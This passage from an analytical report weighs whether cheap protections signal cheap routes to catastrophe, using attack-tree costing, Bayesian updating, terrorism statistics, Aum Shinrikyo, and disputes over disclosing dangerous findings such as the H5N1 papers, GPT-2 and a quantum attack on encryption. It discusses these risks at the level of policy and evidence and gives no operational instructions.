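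## When a cheap protection is evidence of a cheap route to harm

None of the seven cases shows that a small actor could cause a catastrophe as cheaply as somebody prevented one. They fall short for different reasons:

| Case | Was the weakness a cheap route to harm? | Do similar weaknesses remain? | Can somebody turn the protection around? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroid deflection | No. The danger was natural, and steering an asteroid takes a space programme | Yes, in that many harmless asteroids pass close enough to redirect | Yes for a deflection system, hardly for a catalogue |
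| The WannaCry web address | No. The weakness was in the worm | Perhaps, but they would help defenders | Yes, by taking the address offline |
| AI searches for software flaws | Sometimes, though many attacks need several flaws | Yes, including thousands that maintainers know about | Yes. Attackers can run the same search, and a patch shows where the flaw was |
| DNA order screening | No. The gap got an attacker past one step of several | Probably, and some suppliers don't screen | Hardly |
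| The mirror life warning | No. Building the organism would probably take decades | Nobody knows | Hardly, though it might give somebody the idea |
| AI chip controls | No. Chips are only one ingredient | Yes, older chips and remote use | Yes for an off switch, hardly for a location check |
| Limits on copying model weights | No. Reaching the weights is the expensive part | Probably, in office software for example | Hardly |

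Only the software flaws come close to supporting all three claims, and even then a single flaw seldom brings an attacker close to causing a catastrophe. Much of the difference between the cases depends on whether an attacker has to complete a chain of steps or can use any one of many weaknesses.

### Chains and holes

*Attack Trees* (Schneier, 1999) estimates the cost of an attack by taking the cheapest option when any one of several would work, and adding the costs when several steps are all required. A thief can open a safe by picking the lock, cutting through the door or learning the combination, so opening it costs as much as the cheapest of these methods. But to overhear the combination, the thief has to listen in and also get the owner to say it aloud, so the cost is the sum of both steps.

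Suppose a plan to cause mass harm has four required steps, which would cost an attacker $50,000, $300,000, $650,000 and $1 million, or $2 million in total. A defender can make the first step impossible by spending $20,000. That stops the plan for a hundredth of what it would have cost to carry out, and the defense would still cost $20,000 if the last step cost the attacker $1 billion.

Suppose everybody had thought the first step cost $500,000 because of a safeguard, until a researcher found a trick that gets round it for $50,000. The trick makes that step 90 per cent cheaper but the whole route only 18 per cent cheaper, since the total falls from $2.45 million to $2 million. Finding the gap in DNA screening was a discovery of this sort.

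Nuclear weapons are a real example. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, recalls that Ted Taylor, a leading American bomb designer, believed there was a very simple way to make a bomb. Taylor's remarks prompted at least two people to work out their own plausible designs. Nobody is known to have built one, and Nielsen suggests that this may be because the nuclear material is still so hard to get, even for someone with a simple design.

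Holes work differently. Suppose a computer system has 200 holes, any one of which lets an attacker do the maximum damage. The cheapest costs the attacker $5,000 to use, and each costs the defender $2,000 to close, so closing them all costs $400,000. If the defender closes only the cheapest hole, and the next cheapest costs $5,100 to use, the defender has spent $2,000 to raise the attacker's cost by $100. In a milder example from Schneier, a thief can open a safe for $20,000 by bribing the person who knows the combination. If the owner pays that person enough to raise the necessary bribe to $80,000, the cost of the cheapest attack rises only to $60,000, presumably because the thief would hire thugs instead.

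*Why Information Security is Hard* (Anderson 2001) shows how badly this can go for a defender. Anderson imagines a program with a million flaws, each of which takes an average of a billion hours of testing to find. A part-time attacker who tests for 1,000 hours a year finds about one flaw. A defender with dozens of experts and government help can test for 10 million hours a year. Anderson says the defender will find 100,000 flaws in a year and have a 10 per cent chance of finding the attacker's. The stated figures actually give about 10,000 flaws and a 1 per cent chance, so the defender is even worse off than Anderson thought.

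The calculation assumes that the two sides search independently and that every flaw is equally hard to find. Duplicate reports in the Linux kernel suggest that searchers who use the same AI tools find the same flaws far more often than independent searchers would, which gives the defender a better chance of finding the attacker's flaw first.

Anderson also describes how a single repair could remove many flaws. If half of them are variations on one programming mistake, a new compiler (the tool that turns code into a runnable program) might remove that whole half. This is about as close as anything gets to a true case of the symmetry argument, because the repair would be cheap for what it did and would show that the program had contained half a million holes. It also avoids the problem of the wall with fifty gaps, where closing one gap achieved almost nothing, because this repair is like closing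 twenty-five at once. But half the flaws would remain, and the attacker would need 2,000 hours to find one instead of 1,000. To make the search a hundred times longer, the defender would have to remove 99 per cent of the flaws.

Most real attacks combine the two structures. They have several required steps, and there are several ways to complete each step, so

cost of the route = cheapest way through step 1 + cheapest way through step 2 + …

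If the first step of the $2 million plan costs $50,000 but could be done another way for $70,000, blocking the cheaper way adds only $20,000, or 1 per cent, to the cost of the plan. Defenders get the most for their money by blocking a step that can be done in only one way, which is why it matters so much whether every DNA supplier screens its orders.

Defenders can also arrange a system so that an attacker needs several flaws instead of one. *The worst truism in information security* (Gaynor 2018) disputes the saying that attackers need one vulnerability while defenders need to be perfect. If each program runs in its own confined space, an attacker who breaks into one has to find another flaw to get out. If somebody is watching the network, the attacker has to avoid mistakes all the way through. Gaynor concludes that defenders are winning as long as a break-in costs more than the prize is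 worth. That is a good rule for burglars and extortionists, but people who want to cause a catastrophe aren't after a profit and may be willing to spend everything they have, so their limit is the money they can raise. Five people working for a year at $100,000 each, the rate used earlier to put a price on Bostrom's "moderately easy", come to $500,000, and a group with only that much could not carry out the $2 million plan.

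The number of steps matters as well as their cost. Sandberg and Nelson (2020), in *Who Should We Fear More*, found that as the number of steps falls, weak actors can quickly overtake powerful ones as the most likely culprits in a biological attack. Suppose, for illustration, that there are 10,000 weak groups, each with a 30 per cent chance of completing any given step, and one powerful group with a 90 per cent chance. In a plan with nine steps, the powerful group can expect about twice as many successes as all the weak groups together. With eight steps, the weak groups together can expect about 1.5 times as many as the powerful group, and with five steps, about 41 times as many. A discovery that lets an attacker skip several steps is therefore much worse than one that makes a single step cheaper.

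### How much should a find change anybody's mind?

People can price a route they know about by adding up its steps. It is harder to judge whether a find suggests that there are other cheap routes which nobody has noticed. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for changing a probability in the light of evidence, helps here. In its simplest form it uses odds:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the find if cheap routes exist ÷ chance of the find if they don't)

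Suppose someone thinks there is a 10 per cent chance, or odds of 1 to 9, that a small actor could cheaply cause a catastrophe in a given field. They then learn that a cheap protection has been found. If such a find is six times as likely where a cheap route to harm exists as where none does, the odds become 6 to 9, a probability of 40 per cent. If it is only one and a half times as likely, they become 1.5 to 9, or about 14 per cent. If it is equally likely either way, the probability stays at 10 per cent.

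It may be easier to think of 1,000 fields of technology, 100 of which have a cheap route to catastrophe. The percentages here are invented:

| What somebody finds | Share of the 100 fields with a cheap route where it turns up | Share of the 900 without one where it turns up | Ratio | Chance that this field has a cheap route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A weakness in a field that experts have searched hard | 60% (60 fields) | 10% (90 fields) | 6 | 60 of 150, or 40% |
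| A weakness in a field that hardly anybody has searched | 60% (60 fields) | 40% (360 fields) | 1.5 | 60 of 420, or 14% |
| A general protection, such as an air filter | 60% (60 fields) | 60% (540 fields) | 1 | 60 of 600, or 10% |

If someone finds an easy weakness after experts have searched for years, that suggests there were a great many to begin with. In a field that nobody has searched, the first person to look will often find something, whether or not it could lead to a catastrophe. A good air filter works about equally well whether pandemics are easy or impossible to start, so inventing one is no evidence of how easy they are to start.

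By the same rule, a failed search for a cheap route makes one less likely to exist. If a capable team fails to find one, and such a failure is half as likely when a cheap route exists as when none does, a probability of 10 per cent falls to about 5. But failed searches get much less attention than successful ones. If ten teams look and only one has anything to announce, the public hears about that one, and anyone who updates on the announcement alone will be too worried.

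It is also easy to count the same evidence twice. Two independent finds, each with a likelihood ratio of 6, would raise a probability of 10 per cent to 80 per cent. But if both came from the same AI model given much the same instructions, the second adds little to the first.

These ratios are hard to know in practice, and nobody has measured one for a whole field. Estimating them is still useful because it shows what people need to argue about. GovAI's *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* makes a similar case for quantifying the risk that AI helps a lone attacker start an epidemic. A government can't judge how worried to be from a test score alone, but a numerical estimate of the risk can show which assumptions experts disagree about.

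### The benefit already contains the danger

The low price of a protection has no place in this calculation. Suppose somebody says that a $10,000 repair will save an average of 1,000 lives a year, and that an attack through the weakness would kill a million people. The average benefit *B* of closing the weakness completely is

*B* = *p* × *L*

where *p* is the yearly chance of a successful attack through it and *L* is the number of deaths. To save 1,000 lives a year when *L* is a million, *p* must be 1 in 1,000. If the repair cost $10 million instead of $10,000, it would be a worse bargain, but *p* would still have to be 1 in 1,000.

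So anyone who accepts the claimed benefit has already accepted that a damaging attack is fairly likely. They can't treat the repair's low cost as a further reason for alarm, but they can still question the benefit. If the yearly chance of an attack is one in a million, the repair saves one life a year on average. That is still good value for $10,000, but it is no longer a high-leverage way to prevent catastrophe. The formula also overstates the repair's benefit if attackers would use another hole instead.

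Even a large and well-supported benefit doesn't show that an attack is cheap, because *p* covers everybody who might attack. One rich state with a strong motive could make an attack likely even if no small actor could carry one out. Guarding model weights may be worth a lot mainly because of such states. The harm could also be accidental. The warning about mirror life, for example, was mostly about what well-meaning scientists might do. *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech* quotes Rebecca Hersman, a former head of the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, and the biosecurity researcher Cassidy Nelson, who complain that AI companies concentrate on the "lone wolf virus terrorist" and neglect states and organised groups. If they are right, some of the claimed benefit of biological safeguards comes from stopping larger attackers.

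### Cheap because nobody was paid to do it

When nobody has bought a cheap and useful protection, the reason is often that it was nobody's job to buy it, which has nothing to do with how easy it would be to cause harm.

In *System Reliability and Free Riding*, Varian treats the reliability of a shared system as a public good, which people enjoy whether or not they helped to provide it, so each is tempted to leave the work to the others. The result depends on how their efforts combine. Sometimes the total counts, as when neighbours pile up sandbags against a flood. Sometimes safety depends on the least careful person, as when one tenant keeps propping open the street door. Sometimes the best single effort protects everybody. Registering the WannaCry address was this last kind of effort, while patching depended on every owner.

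Suppose a safeguard costs a company $50,000 and saves the public $10 million, of which the company's share is $20,000. The company would lose $30,000 by installing it, so it doesn't. A charity that pays for the safeguard ten years later gets $200 of public benefit for every dollar it spends. That return was still available because the company had too little incentive to install the safeguard. The high return doesn't show that an attack would be cheap, because an attack that costs a thousand dollars and one that costs a billion can do the same expected damage, since a billionaire or a government might carry out the second.

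Anderson thinks perverse incentives cause at least as much insecurity as technical shortcomings do, and a later textbook chapter, *Economics*, describes how researchers came to this view in about 2000. DNA suppliers that have to compete with careless rivals are a good example of companies with perverse incentives.

Neglect is only partly reassuring, however. It explains why a fix was cheap, but it also means that nobody has checked for other weaknesses. If a defender with ordinary skills found a serious weakness after a week of looking, an attacker with similar skills might do the same, whereas few attackers could repeat a discovery that took a team of specialists five years and a lucky accident. The length of the search and the skill it took are therefore much better evidence of how easily an attacker could find a weakness than the price of the repair, and people who report a weakness could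 easily record both. For software, duplicate reports of the same flaw are further evidence that it was easy to find.

### Bad news can come with a safer world

People learn about a danger from a discovery and may also be able to use the discovery to reduce that danger. The first effect can raise their estimate of the risk while the second lowers it.

Suppose most people put the risk of some catastrophe at 1 per cent a year, but an undiscovered weakness makes it 3 per cent. A researcher finds the weakness and repairs it, which brings the risk down to 1.5 per cent. Most people's estimate then rises from 1 to 1.5 per cent, even though the actual risk has halved.

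Project Glasswing alarmed many people by revealing thousands of serious flaws in widely used software, but how alarmed they were doesn't show how much the project changed the danger. The flaws already existed, and one in OpenBSD was 27 years old. Maintainers made the world safer by patching such flaws, though the tools and techniques used to find them may have made it more dangerous, to the extent that attackers gained access to similar ones.

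A protection can also create a new risk without revealing an existing one. Installing off switches in AI chips, for example, would create a new risk but give nobody a reason to raise their estimate of existing risks. A long search that finds no weaknesses is good news, but it doesn't protect anyone by itself.

To decide whether a discovery did any good, people therefore need to compare the risk now with what it would have been without the discovery. How much their risk estimate changed when they learned of the discovery only measures how surprised they were.

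### If it is so easy, why has nobody done it?

The strongest objection to the idea that there are cheap routes to catastrophe is that nobody seems to have taken one. The deadliest terrorist attack on record, on 11 September 2001, killed nearly 3,000 people, far fewer than many natural disasters and wars have killed.

Smaller attacks on record can help us estimate the chance of a very large one. Clauset and Woodard (2012), in *Estimating the Historical and Future Probabilities of Large Terrorist Events*, analysed 13,274 deadly attacks from 1968 to 2007. The September 11 attacks killed almost six times as many people as the next largest, a set of truck bombings in Sinjar, Iraq, in 2007, but they do not seem to have been a freak event. Clauset and Woodard removed them from the data, fitted several curves to the sizes of the remaining attacks, and estimated an 11 to 35 per cent chance of an attack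 that large over the 40 years, depending on the curve. They got a similar result using only attacks up to 1998.

Large attacks were as common as they were because attack sizes have a heavy tail, which means very large attacks are rare, but much less rare than most people would guess. On one of the curves that fit well, an attack that kills at least ten times as many people is only about 25 times as rare. Someone in 1998 who assumed the worst attack so far was the worst possible would have been badly wrong, and could have seen the risk of a larger one from the pattern of smaller attacks.

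The same curve gives little support to fears of a global catastrophe. If it continued up to 1.2 billion deaths, Bostrom's threshold for the devastation of civilisation, and the world had 2,000 deadly attacks a year, as in 2007, the yearly chance of an attack that deadly would be about one in 1.5 billion. In *Can a conflict cause human extinction?*, the forum writer Vasco Grilo describes a more elaborate calculation of this kind, which fits 111 types of curve to deaths from past terrorist attacks. In a comment on *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Grilo puts the yearly chance that terrorists cause human extinction at 4.35 × 10⁻¹⁵, or about one in 230 trillion.

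These figures are far too confident. They assume that future attacks will come from the same process as past ones, which were mostly bombings and shootings. Suppose somebody is 99 per cent sure that this assumption holds, but thinks the yearly chance is 1 in 10,000 if it fails. Their overall estimate should then be about one in a million, over 200 million times Grilo's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the 1 per cent of doubt. *AI will make biological extinction risks worse before it makes them better* compares this to nuclear winter. There was no risk of nuclear winter in 1900, because nobody knew how to make a nuclear weapon, and no amount of data on nineteenth-century wars would have shown that the risk could arise.

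Biological attacks are the most relevant part of the record, since a disease can spread beyond the people an attacker reaches directly. Olvera, in *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked*, counts only one fatal bioterrorist attack since the 1980s, the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people. Other incidents, including an attempt to influence a local election by spreading *Salmonella*, killed nobody. The biosecurity professionals Olvera interviewed said fatal attacks are rare mainly because biological weapons are hard to make and are bad weapons. An attacker can't aim a virus or control when it spreads, so people with ordinary goals choose bombs or guns.

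### What Aum Shinrikyo shows

Discussions of this record nearly always cite Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that released the nerve gas sarin on the Tokyo subway in March 1995, killing thirteen people and injuring thousands. The cult had ample resources. According to Nielsen, it had more than 10,000 recruits by the mid-1990s, some of them trained scientists, and it bought a sheep station in Australia to look for uranium. Kallenborn and Ackerman (2023), in *Existential Terrorism*, add that it sought chemical, biological and nuclear weapons and even a machine for causing earthquakes.

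Nielsen quotes a historian as saying that the police found enough sarin to kill over four million people. Whatever the basis for that figure, the gap between it and the thirteen people killed shows how misleading it is to estimate the cost of an attack from the cost of one ingredient. Aum was much larger and richer than what this report calls a small actor, and it still failed at the later steps.

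Aum's aim is less clear. Kallenborn and Ackerman say it hoped to start an apocalyptic war. But as FJehn recounts, the sociologist Mark Juergensmeyer interviewed members after the attack and concluded that they didn't want to destroy humanity. He concluded that they expected others to start a nuclear war, and hoped to survive it and hold power in Japan afterwards. If that is right, Aum's failure is weaker evidence of what a group that wanted to kill everybody could achieve. It would also mean that the best-known example of such a group wasn't one, which makes the danger look smaller.

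Kallenborn and Ackerman conclude that terrorists are extremely unlikely to destroy humanity in the near to medium term. Besides attacking directly, terrorists might sabotage a protection when the world badly needed it, or cause so much disruption that governments neglected other dangers. Either of these indirect routes might require only modest abilities, but would cause a catastrophe only in very particular circumstances. The attacks on the WannaCry address fit this description because they were dangerous only while a worm was already spreading.

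### The sceptics and the reply

The philosopher David Thorstad thinks many people have greatly exaggerated biological risks. His *Exaggerating the risks* (2023) disputes Toby Ord's estimate, in *The Precipice*, of a 1 in 30 chance that an engineered pandemic causes an existential catastrophe by 2100. Ord points out that biotechnology is becoming available to more people and asks what will happen when these include a group like Aum. Thorstad replies that this question isn't an argument. To support such a high number, Ord would need to show that ordinary groups will soon be able to make a disease that could end civilisation. Thorstad notes that, in one leading expert's opinion, even the Soviet Union, with thousands of scientists and twenty years of work, didn't produce a biological weapon that would have changed the outcome of a battle.

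Thorstad also relies on Jefferson and colleagues (2014), who in *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity* list as a "myth" the claim that amateur biology will give terrorists the knowledge and tools they need. They expected any attack to be crude and to kill far fewer people than the usual scenarios suggest. This was a reasonable reading of the evidence in 2014, but AI models have since become much better at giving the kind of advice that amateurs lacked. *AI designs genomes from scratch & outperforms virologists at lab work* (2026) cites a test of practical troubleshooting in virology on which models scored 45 per cent and expert virologists 22 per cent. Doing well on a written test is very different from succeeding in a laboratory, as the trial in which about 94 per cent of beginners failed shows, but the models' scores weaken an argument that depended on good advice being scarce.

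Thorstad is right that people who give high estimates should support them with a detailed argument. But Thorstad's case is about existential catastrophe, and much harm falls short of that. Thorstad cites a US government report on risky virus research in which the largest toll was 80 million deaths. The report doesn't mention any threat to humanity's existence, yet 80 million deaths would be a catastrophe by nearly any definition. A reader can accept Thorstad's whole case and still think that preventing pandemics is urgent.

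People who worry about engineered pandemics also reply that the argument from history is based on the wrong attackers. Most terrorists want something, such as a change of government, that killing everybody would not achieve. But a small attack would be useless to the few people who think the world would be better without humans, so they would not appear in the record until they were able to carry out a large one. If technology makes that possible, the death toll of the worst attack could go from five to billions without any attacks of intermediate size.

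This reply explains why the record might show nothing, but it is hard to test, because the record would be expected to show nothing whether or not the danger is real. The number of people who could carry out an attack provides a partial test. Suppose that one person in a million wants to destroy civilisation, the low end of Bostrom's guess, and that such people are as common among those with the necessary skills as among everyone else. If 30,000 people know how to use some route to catastrophe, there is a 97 per cent chance that none of them wants to. If ten million people know how, about ten of them will want to, and the chance that none does is less than 1 in 20,000.

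Decades without a catastrophic attack are therefore good evidence that no such route has been within reach of tens of millions of people. They are poor evidence about a route that only a few thousand specialists could use, and almost no evidence about one that became cheap last year.

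## What to publish, to whom and when

Anyone who finds a serious weakness has to decide whom to tell. A warning has to explain the danger to persuade people, but the explanation may give an attacker what they need. Bostrom illustrates this problem with Leo Szilard, who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and later tried to persuade other physicists not to publish work that led towards a bomb. Few would agree unless he explained why, but explaining would spread the idea he wanted to contain.

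Telling only trusted people can also go wrong. Szilard and Albert Einstein took their warning to President Roosevelt, and the US government responded by building the bomb as fast as it could. The Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat realised in 1939 that uranium could produce an enormous explosion, and at first vowed to tell nobody. According to *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016), he confided in colleagues when war broke out because he feared that Germany was working on a bomb, and this set off the British bomb project. Rotblat later decided that he had overestimated the German threat.

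### A warning that people can check but not use

In March 2026, researchers at Google tried to avoid Szilard's dilemma. They had found a way for a future quantum computer to use fewer resources to break the encryption that protects cryptocurrencies and many other systems. Babbush and Neven (2026), in *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly*, estimated that the attack would need fewer than 500,000 qubits, the basic units of such a machine, about a twentieth of the previous estimate. No existing machine could run the attack, but replacing the encryption takes years, so the people who rely on it needed to know about the attack.

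Google's researchers kept the design of a crucial step in the attack secret and published a zero-knowledge proof, a mathematical way to show that a claim is true without revealing anything else. For example, a zero-knowledge proof can show that somebody ran a program that adds two secret numbers and got 5, without revealing whether the numbers were 2 and 3 or 1 and 4. In Google's case, the program tested the secret design on 9,024 random inputs and counted the resources it used.

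The improvement stayed secret for two months. On 1 June, Craig Gidney, who had found it, announced in *The French have the Quantum Circuits* (2026) that a researcher in France had matched it. *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms* (Schrottenloher, 2026) describes a design that needs about 1.5 per cent more qubits but 6.5 to 10 per cent fewer of the most demanding operations. According to Gidney, Schrottenloher had combined ideas from papers that the Google team had already published.

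Gidney had not expected the secret to last the year, and gives three reasons why this kind of secrecy fails. Announcing a hidden solution attracts people to the problem. Knowing that a solution exists also makes it easier to find. The student George Dantzig, for example, solved two open problems in statistics because he thought they were homework. Criminals and spies also learn from the announcement who has the secret. Gidney now thinks researchers should publish such results openly.

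One case from a small field, where the main ideas were already in print, can't show how long other secrets would last. But two months is very little time for people who need years to replace their encryption. Schrottenloher's success also shows how easily others could repeat the work. It doesn't show that an attack would be cheap, because an attacker would still need the quantum computer.

The proof had flaws. The security company Trail of Bits forged a proof of an even better attack that didn't exist, as it describes in *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026). Google fixed the errors, which did not affect its scientific claims.

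Reputation still mattered. In *Improved quantum attack on ECDSA from Google?* (2026), a poster to a cryptography mailing list who usually doubted claims with secret details found this one more credible because well-known researchers had signed it and Google had set itself an early deadline for changing its encryption. In principle, a zero-knowledge proof should be most useful to a researcher with no reputation. But it works only for claims that a program can test, so nobody could have used one to show that mirror bacteria would evade the immune system.

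### Who gains from a published finding?

In February 2019 OpenAI delayed the full release of GPT-2, an early text-writing model, because it feared that people would use the model to produce fake news and reviews. Critics replied with arguments from computer security, where researchers usually publish flaws after warning the software's makers. Two master's students at Brown University rebuilt the model and released it, partly to show that holding it back was pointless. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) explains what arguments from computer security leave out, using a framework of four main questions.

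Publishing a finding does less harm if attackers would discover it themselves or learn it from one another. But Shevlane and Dafoe reject the excuse that another researcher will soon publish it. They think researchers should ask what decision they would want everybody in the field to make, since otherwise each can justify publishing by pointing to the others.

**Can attackers use it?** Attackers have to find the work, understand it and obtain whatever else they need. Research meant for defence may also help them, for example if a detector's design shows how to avoid detection. Shevlane and Dafoe say that publication most helps people in a "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to use a finding but not to make it themselves. Suppose 1,000 people want to misuse a result, but 900 couldn't apply it and 10 would discover it themselves. Publishing the paper helps the other 90. If the researchers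 also release a ready-made tool that 500 of the 1,000 could use, they help 490.

Publishing a weakness can alert defenders and bring in more people to look for a fix, but this helps little if the defenders already knew or if no fix is possible. A small change can remove some weaknesses, but others are part of how the system works. Detecting an attack may be enough if somebody can respond in time.

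**How quickly can the fix spread?** A company can repair its own website for everyone at once, but changing millions of door locks, or the habits of millions of people, takes much longer.

Software flaws are fairly easy to find, so attackers may already know about them. A patch often takes only weeks to write, removes the flaw completely and reaches users over the internet. These are good reasons to publish a flaw once the software's makers have had time to repair it.

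Other weaknesses can be much harder to fix. In 2003 Matt Blaze showed that someone with one ordinary key to a building could work out its master key. The only complete remedy was to stop using master keys, and owners would have had to change their locks building by building. Locksmiths called the publication irresponsible. Shevlane and Dafoe also imagine publishing research on uranium enrichment in the 1960s. It would have helped more countries build bombs, but it wouldn't have helped anyone build better shelters.

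Misuse of AI often exploits habits that people have good reason to keep. For example, criminals used an artificial voice to impersonate a chief executive on the telephone. This worked because people recognise one another by voice, a habit that can't be patched like a software flaw. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would make misuse worse in a significant share of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws would.

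Their description of software has become less accurate since 2020. AI tools make attackers more likely to find a given flaw even if nobody publishes it, which strengthens the case for publishing. But maintainers now receive reports faster than they can write patches, so publishing details on a fixed schedule is harder to justify. Researchers therefore can't decide what to publish, or when, by appealing to what the security field has always done.

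### Two disputes in biology

In 2001 Australian researchers trying to control mouse numbers reported that an altered mousepox virus had killed vaccinated mice. Mousepox is related to smallpox, and some readers feared that the result would help somebody defeat the smallpox vaccine and thought it should have stayed secret. The Australian government considered publication safer, partly because another team might otherwise make a dangerous virus without realising it. Some experts said the paper had helped security by showing that a vaccine alone was not enough and by encouraging work on drugs. Other scientists at the same institution thought the result was predictable and the experiment should never have happened.

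If the critics are right that the result was predictable, attackers learned less from the paper, so publishing it looks safer. But the experiment would also have been less valuable, which makes the decision to do it look worse.

A longer dispute began in 2011, when two research teams found that the H5N1 bird flu virus could gain the ability to spread between mammals. Few people had caught the virus, but it killed 454 of the 860 patients confirmed between 2003 and early 2018. Opponents of publication worried that the details would make a harmful strain much easier to produce. Supporters said that health agencies needed the details to recognise a dangerous change in the virus in wild birds. A US advisory board recommended against publishing the papers as submitted, influenza researchers suspended similar work, and governments and the WHO held many meetings. Both papers appeared in 2012.

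Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018), in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, use these disputes to support three recommendations:

1. Consider how people might misuse the results before starting the work.
2. Work out how much the results would help people with good intentions, and how much they would help those with bad ones.
3. Release the results in whatever way gives the first group the greatest advantage over the second.

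The first recommendation would have helped most in both disputes. By the time the arguments about publication began, the experiments were over, several people knew the results, and the public quarrel was drawing attention to the results that experts found frightening. The National Academies' *Dual Use Research of Concern in the Life Sciences* (2017) records a similar view from the microbiologist Michael Imperiale, who wanted funders to identify risky projects at the start. He thought it unfair to leave this to journals, because most editors and reviewers have no training in it.

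For the second, Lewis and colleagues compare dangerous knowledge to a puzzle. The piece that is hardest to find is the most hazardous, and each piece is less hazardous while many others are missing. They also advise researchers to consider what future technology will make possible, and to be cautious when they are unsure how large a hazard is. The H5N1 papers are difficult to judge this way because a pandemic could also arise naturally. Keeping the details secret would hinder an attacker, but it would also hinder the people watching for a natural pandemic.

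The third leaves room for options between full publication and silence, such as checking who wants the data or not pointing out how somebody could misuse a result. Philip Campbell, then the editor of *Nature*, told the National Academies that the journal had decided in 2012 not to remove key findings from papers or send them only to selected readers. He asked who would hold the data, who would choose the readers, and how a university could keep such material confidential. The managed access scheme that IBBIS runs for Microsoft's work on DNA screening settles who holds the data and who chooses the readers, but it relies on signed promises to keep the material confidential.

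### When a warning attracts attackers

Late in 2001 Alan Cullison, a reporter for the *Wall Street Journal*, bought two computers in Kabul that the seller said had come from the office of al-Qaeda's military chief. They contained a message about chemical and biological weapons, dated 15 April 1999, from Ayman al-Zawahiri, who later led al-Qaeda. *Revisiting Al-Qa`ida's Anthrax Program* (Pita and Gunaratna, 2009) quotes him as writing that "we only became aware of them when the enemy drew our attention to them". He explained that the enemy had repeatedly expressed concern that such weapons were simple to make from easily available materials.

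Pita and Gunaratna suggest that he may have had William Cohen in mind. In 1997 Cohen, then the US defence secretary, held up a bag of sugar on television and said that the same amount of anthrax could kill half the people in Washington. The former CIA director George Tenet said instead that Aum Shinrikyo's 1995 attack on the Tokyo subway aroused al-Qaeda's interest. Both accounts may be true, since the same people would have heard about the attack and the alarm that followed.

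The memo is good evidence that one al-Qaeda leader believed public warnings had given his group the idea. It doesn't show that the group would otherwise have missed weapons that had been in the news for years, or that the warnings gave al-Qaeda the ability to do harm. The project's first budget was only $2,000 to $4,000, and no attack is known to have resulted from it. Many later discussions repeat the claim, but this adds no evidence if they all rely on this memo.

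Lewis and colleagues give an older example. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 publicly renounced biological weapons. This suggested to Japan that Western powers thought the weapons useful, and Japan later developed and used its own. Two cases are too few to estimate how often warnings attract attackers.

By his own account, al-Zawahiri was attracted by the claim that the weapons were easy to make, which may have been wrong. Carnegie Endowment's *Exaggerating the threat of bioterrorism* (2006) summarises a report in which the biological weapons expert Milton Leitenberg argued that people had "systematically and deliberately exaggerated" the risk of bioterrorism. Exaggerated warnings mislead the public and may also encourage attackers.

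The symmetry argument can become a warning of this kind. Anyone who announces a cheap protection and adds that an attack must be equally cheap tells potential attackers, usually without good evidence, that they could succeed. Someone announcing the protection can leave out the claim about attacks.

### One optimist is enough

Often several people know the same secret, and any of them can publish it. Suppose that five people have found a weakness that would do more harm than good if it became public, and that each has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly judging publication safe. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one publishes is

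*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.41

where *p* is each person's chance of making the mistake and *n* is the number of people. So a mistake that each person would make only one time in ten happens 41 per cent of the time. With 20 people the figure is 88 per cent.

Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse. Nobody in the example is selfish or unusually careless, but the outcome depends on whoever is most optimistic. In the late 1970s, for instance, probably only four governments knew how a hydrogen bomb works, and all kept it secret. Then the staff of *The Progressive*, an American magazine, pieced the mechanism together and published it because they believed nuclear secrecy was fuelling the Cold War.

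The chance of publication is 41 per cent only if the five people make their mistakes independently. If they all rely on the same faulty analysis, they will tend to be right or wrong together, and the chance could be as low as 10 per cent. More often they will share only some of their information, and the chance will be somewhere in between.

Bostrom and colleagues propose several remedies. People can share their reasoning before they decide. They can also allow for the likelihood that anyone who wants to go ahead when the others don't has overestimated the benefits, as auction winners often overestimate the value of what they buy. Or they can let the group decide. If the five people in the example take a majority vote, the group goes ahead wrongly only if at least three of them make the mistake, and the chance of that is less than 1 per cent.

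Giving each of them a veto would be a poor solution. Suppose the five have a warning that would do more good than harm, and each has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly thinking it too dangerous. If one objection is enough to stop publication, there is a 41 per cent chance that the public never receives the warning.

Voting also raises Szilard's dilemma again, because voters need to know something about the danger. If the people who share a secret can't safely identify or contact one another, Bostrom and colleagues suggest that each should imagine the vote and publish only if they expect most of the others would agree. An existing body, such as a security team that handles similar reports every week, may do better. In 1974 American microbiologists took a more public approach by agreeing to pause a new kind of genetic research until they could discuss its safety. The pause held until participants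 at a 1975 conference at Asilomar agreed on guidelines.

### What secrecy can hide

Some people who acted alone were right to do so. In 1971 Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going. Most of his colleagues with access to the papers presumably opposed leaking them, so he would have lost a vote on it. Bostrom and colleagues admit that history doesn't clearly favour conformity, and a forum post, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, builds on that admission. But Bostrom and colleagues add that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that scholars in earlier centuries may have been too obedient for other reasons.

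They also suggest letting outsiders vote. This matters a lot for security weaknesses, because the people who know about one often include those who caused it. A company that would have to pay for a repair is not a neutral judge of whether to tell its customers about the fault. Babbush and Neven note that some forms of coordinated disclosure set a strict deadline, which keeps the makers from using secrecy as an excuse to do nothing.

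Secrecy can also make scientific mistakes harder to discover. In 2013 researchers reported a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins seemed unable to neutralise. With a journal's agreement, they withheld its genetic sequence until there was a treatment. According to Lewis and colleagues, this also limited how many laboratories could work on a treatment. When other laboratories eventually received samples, they found that an existing antitoxin worked.

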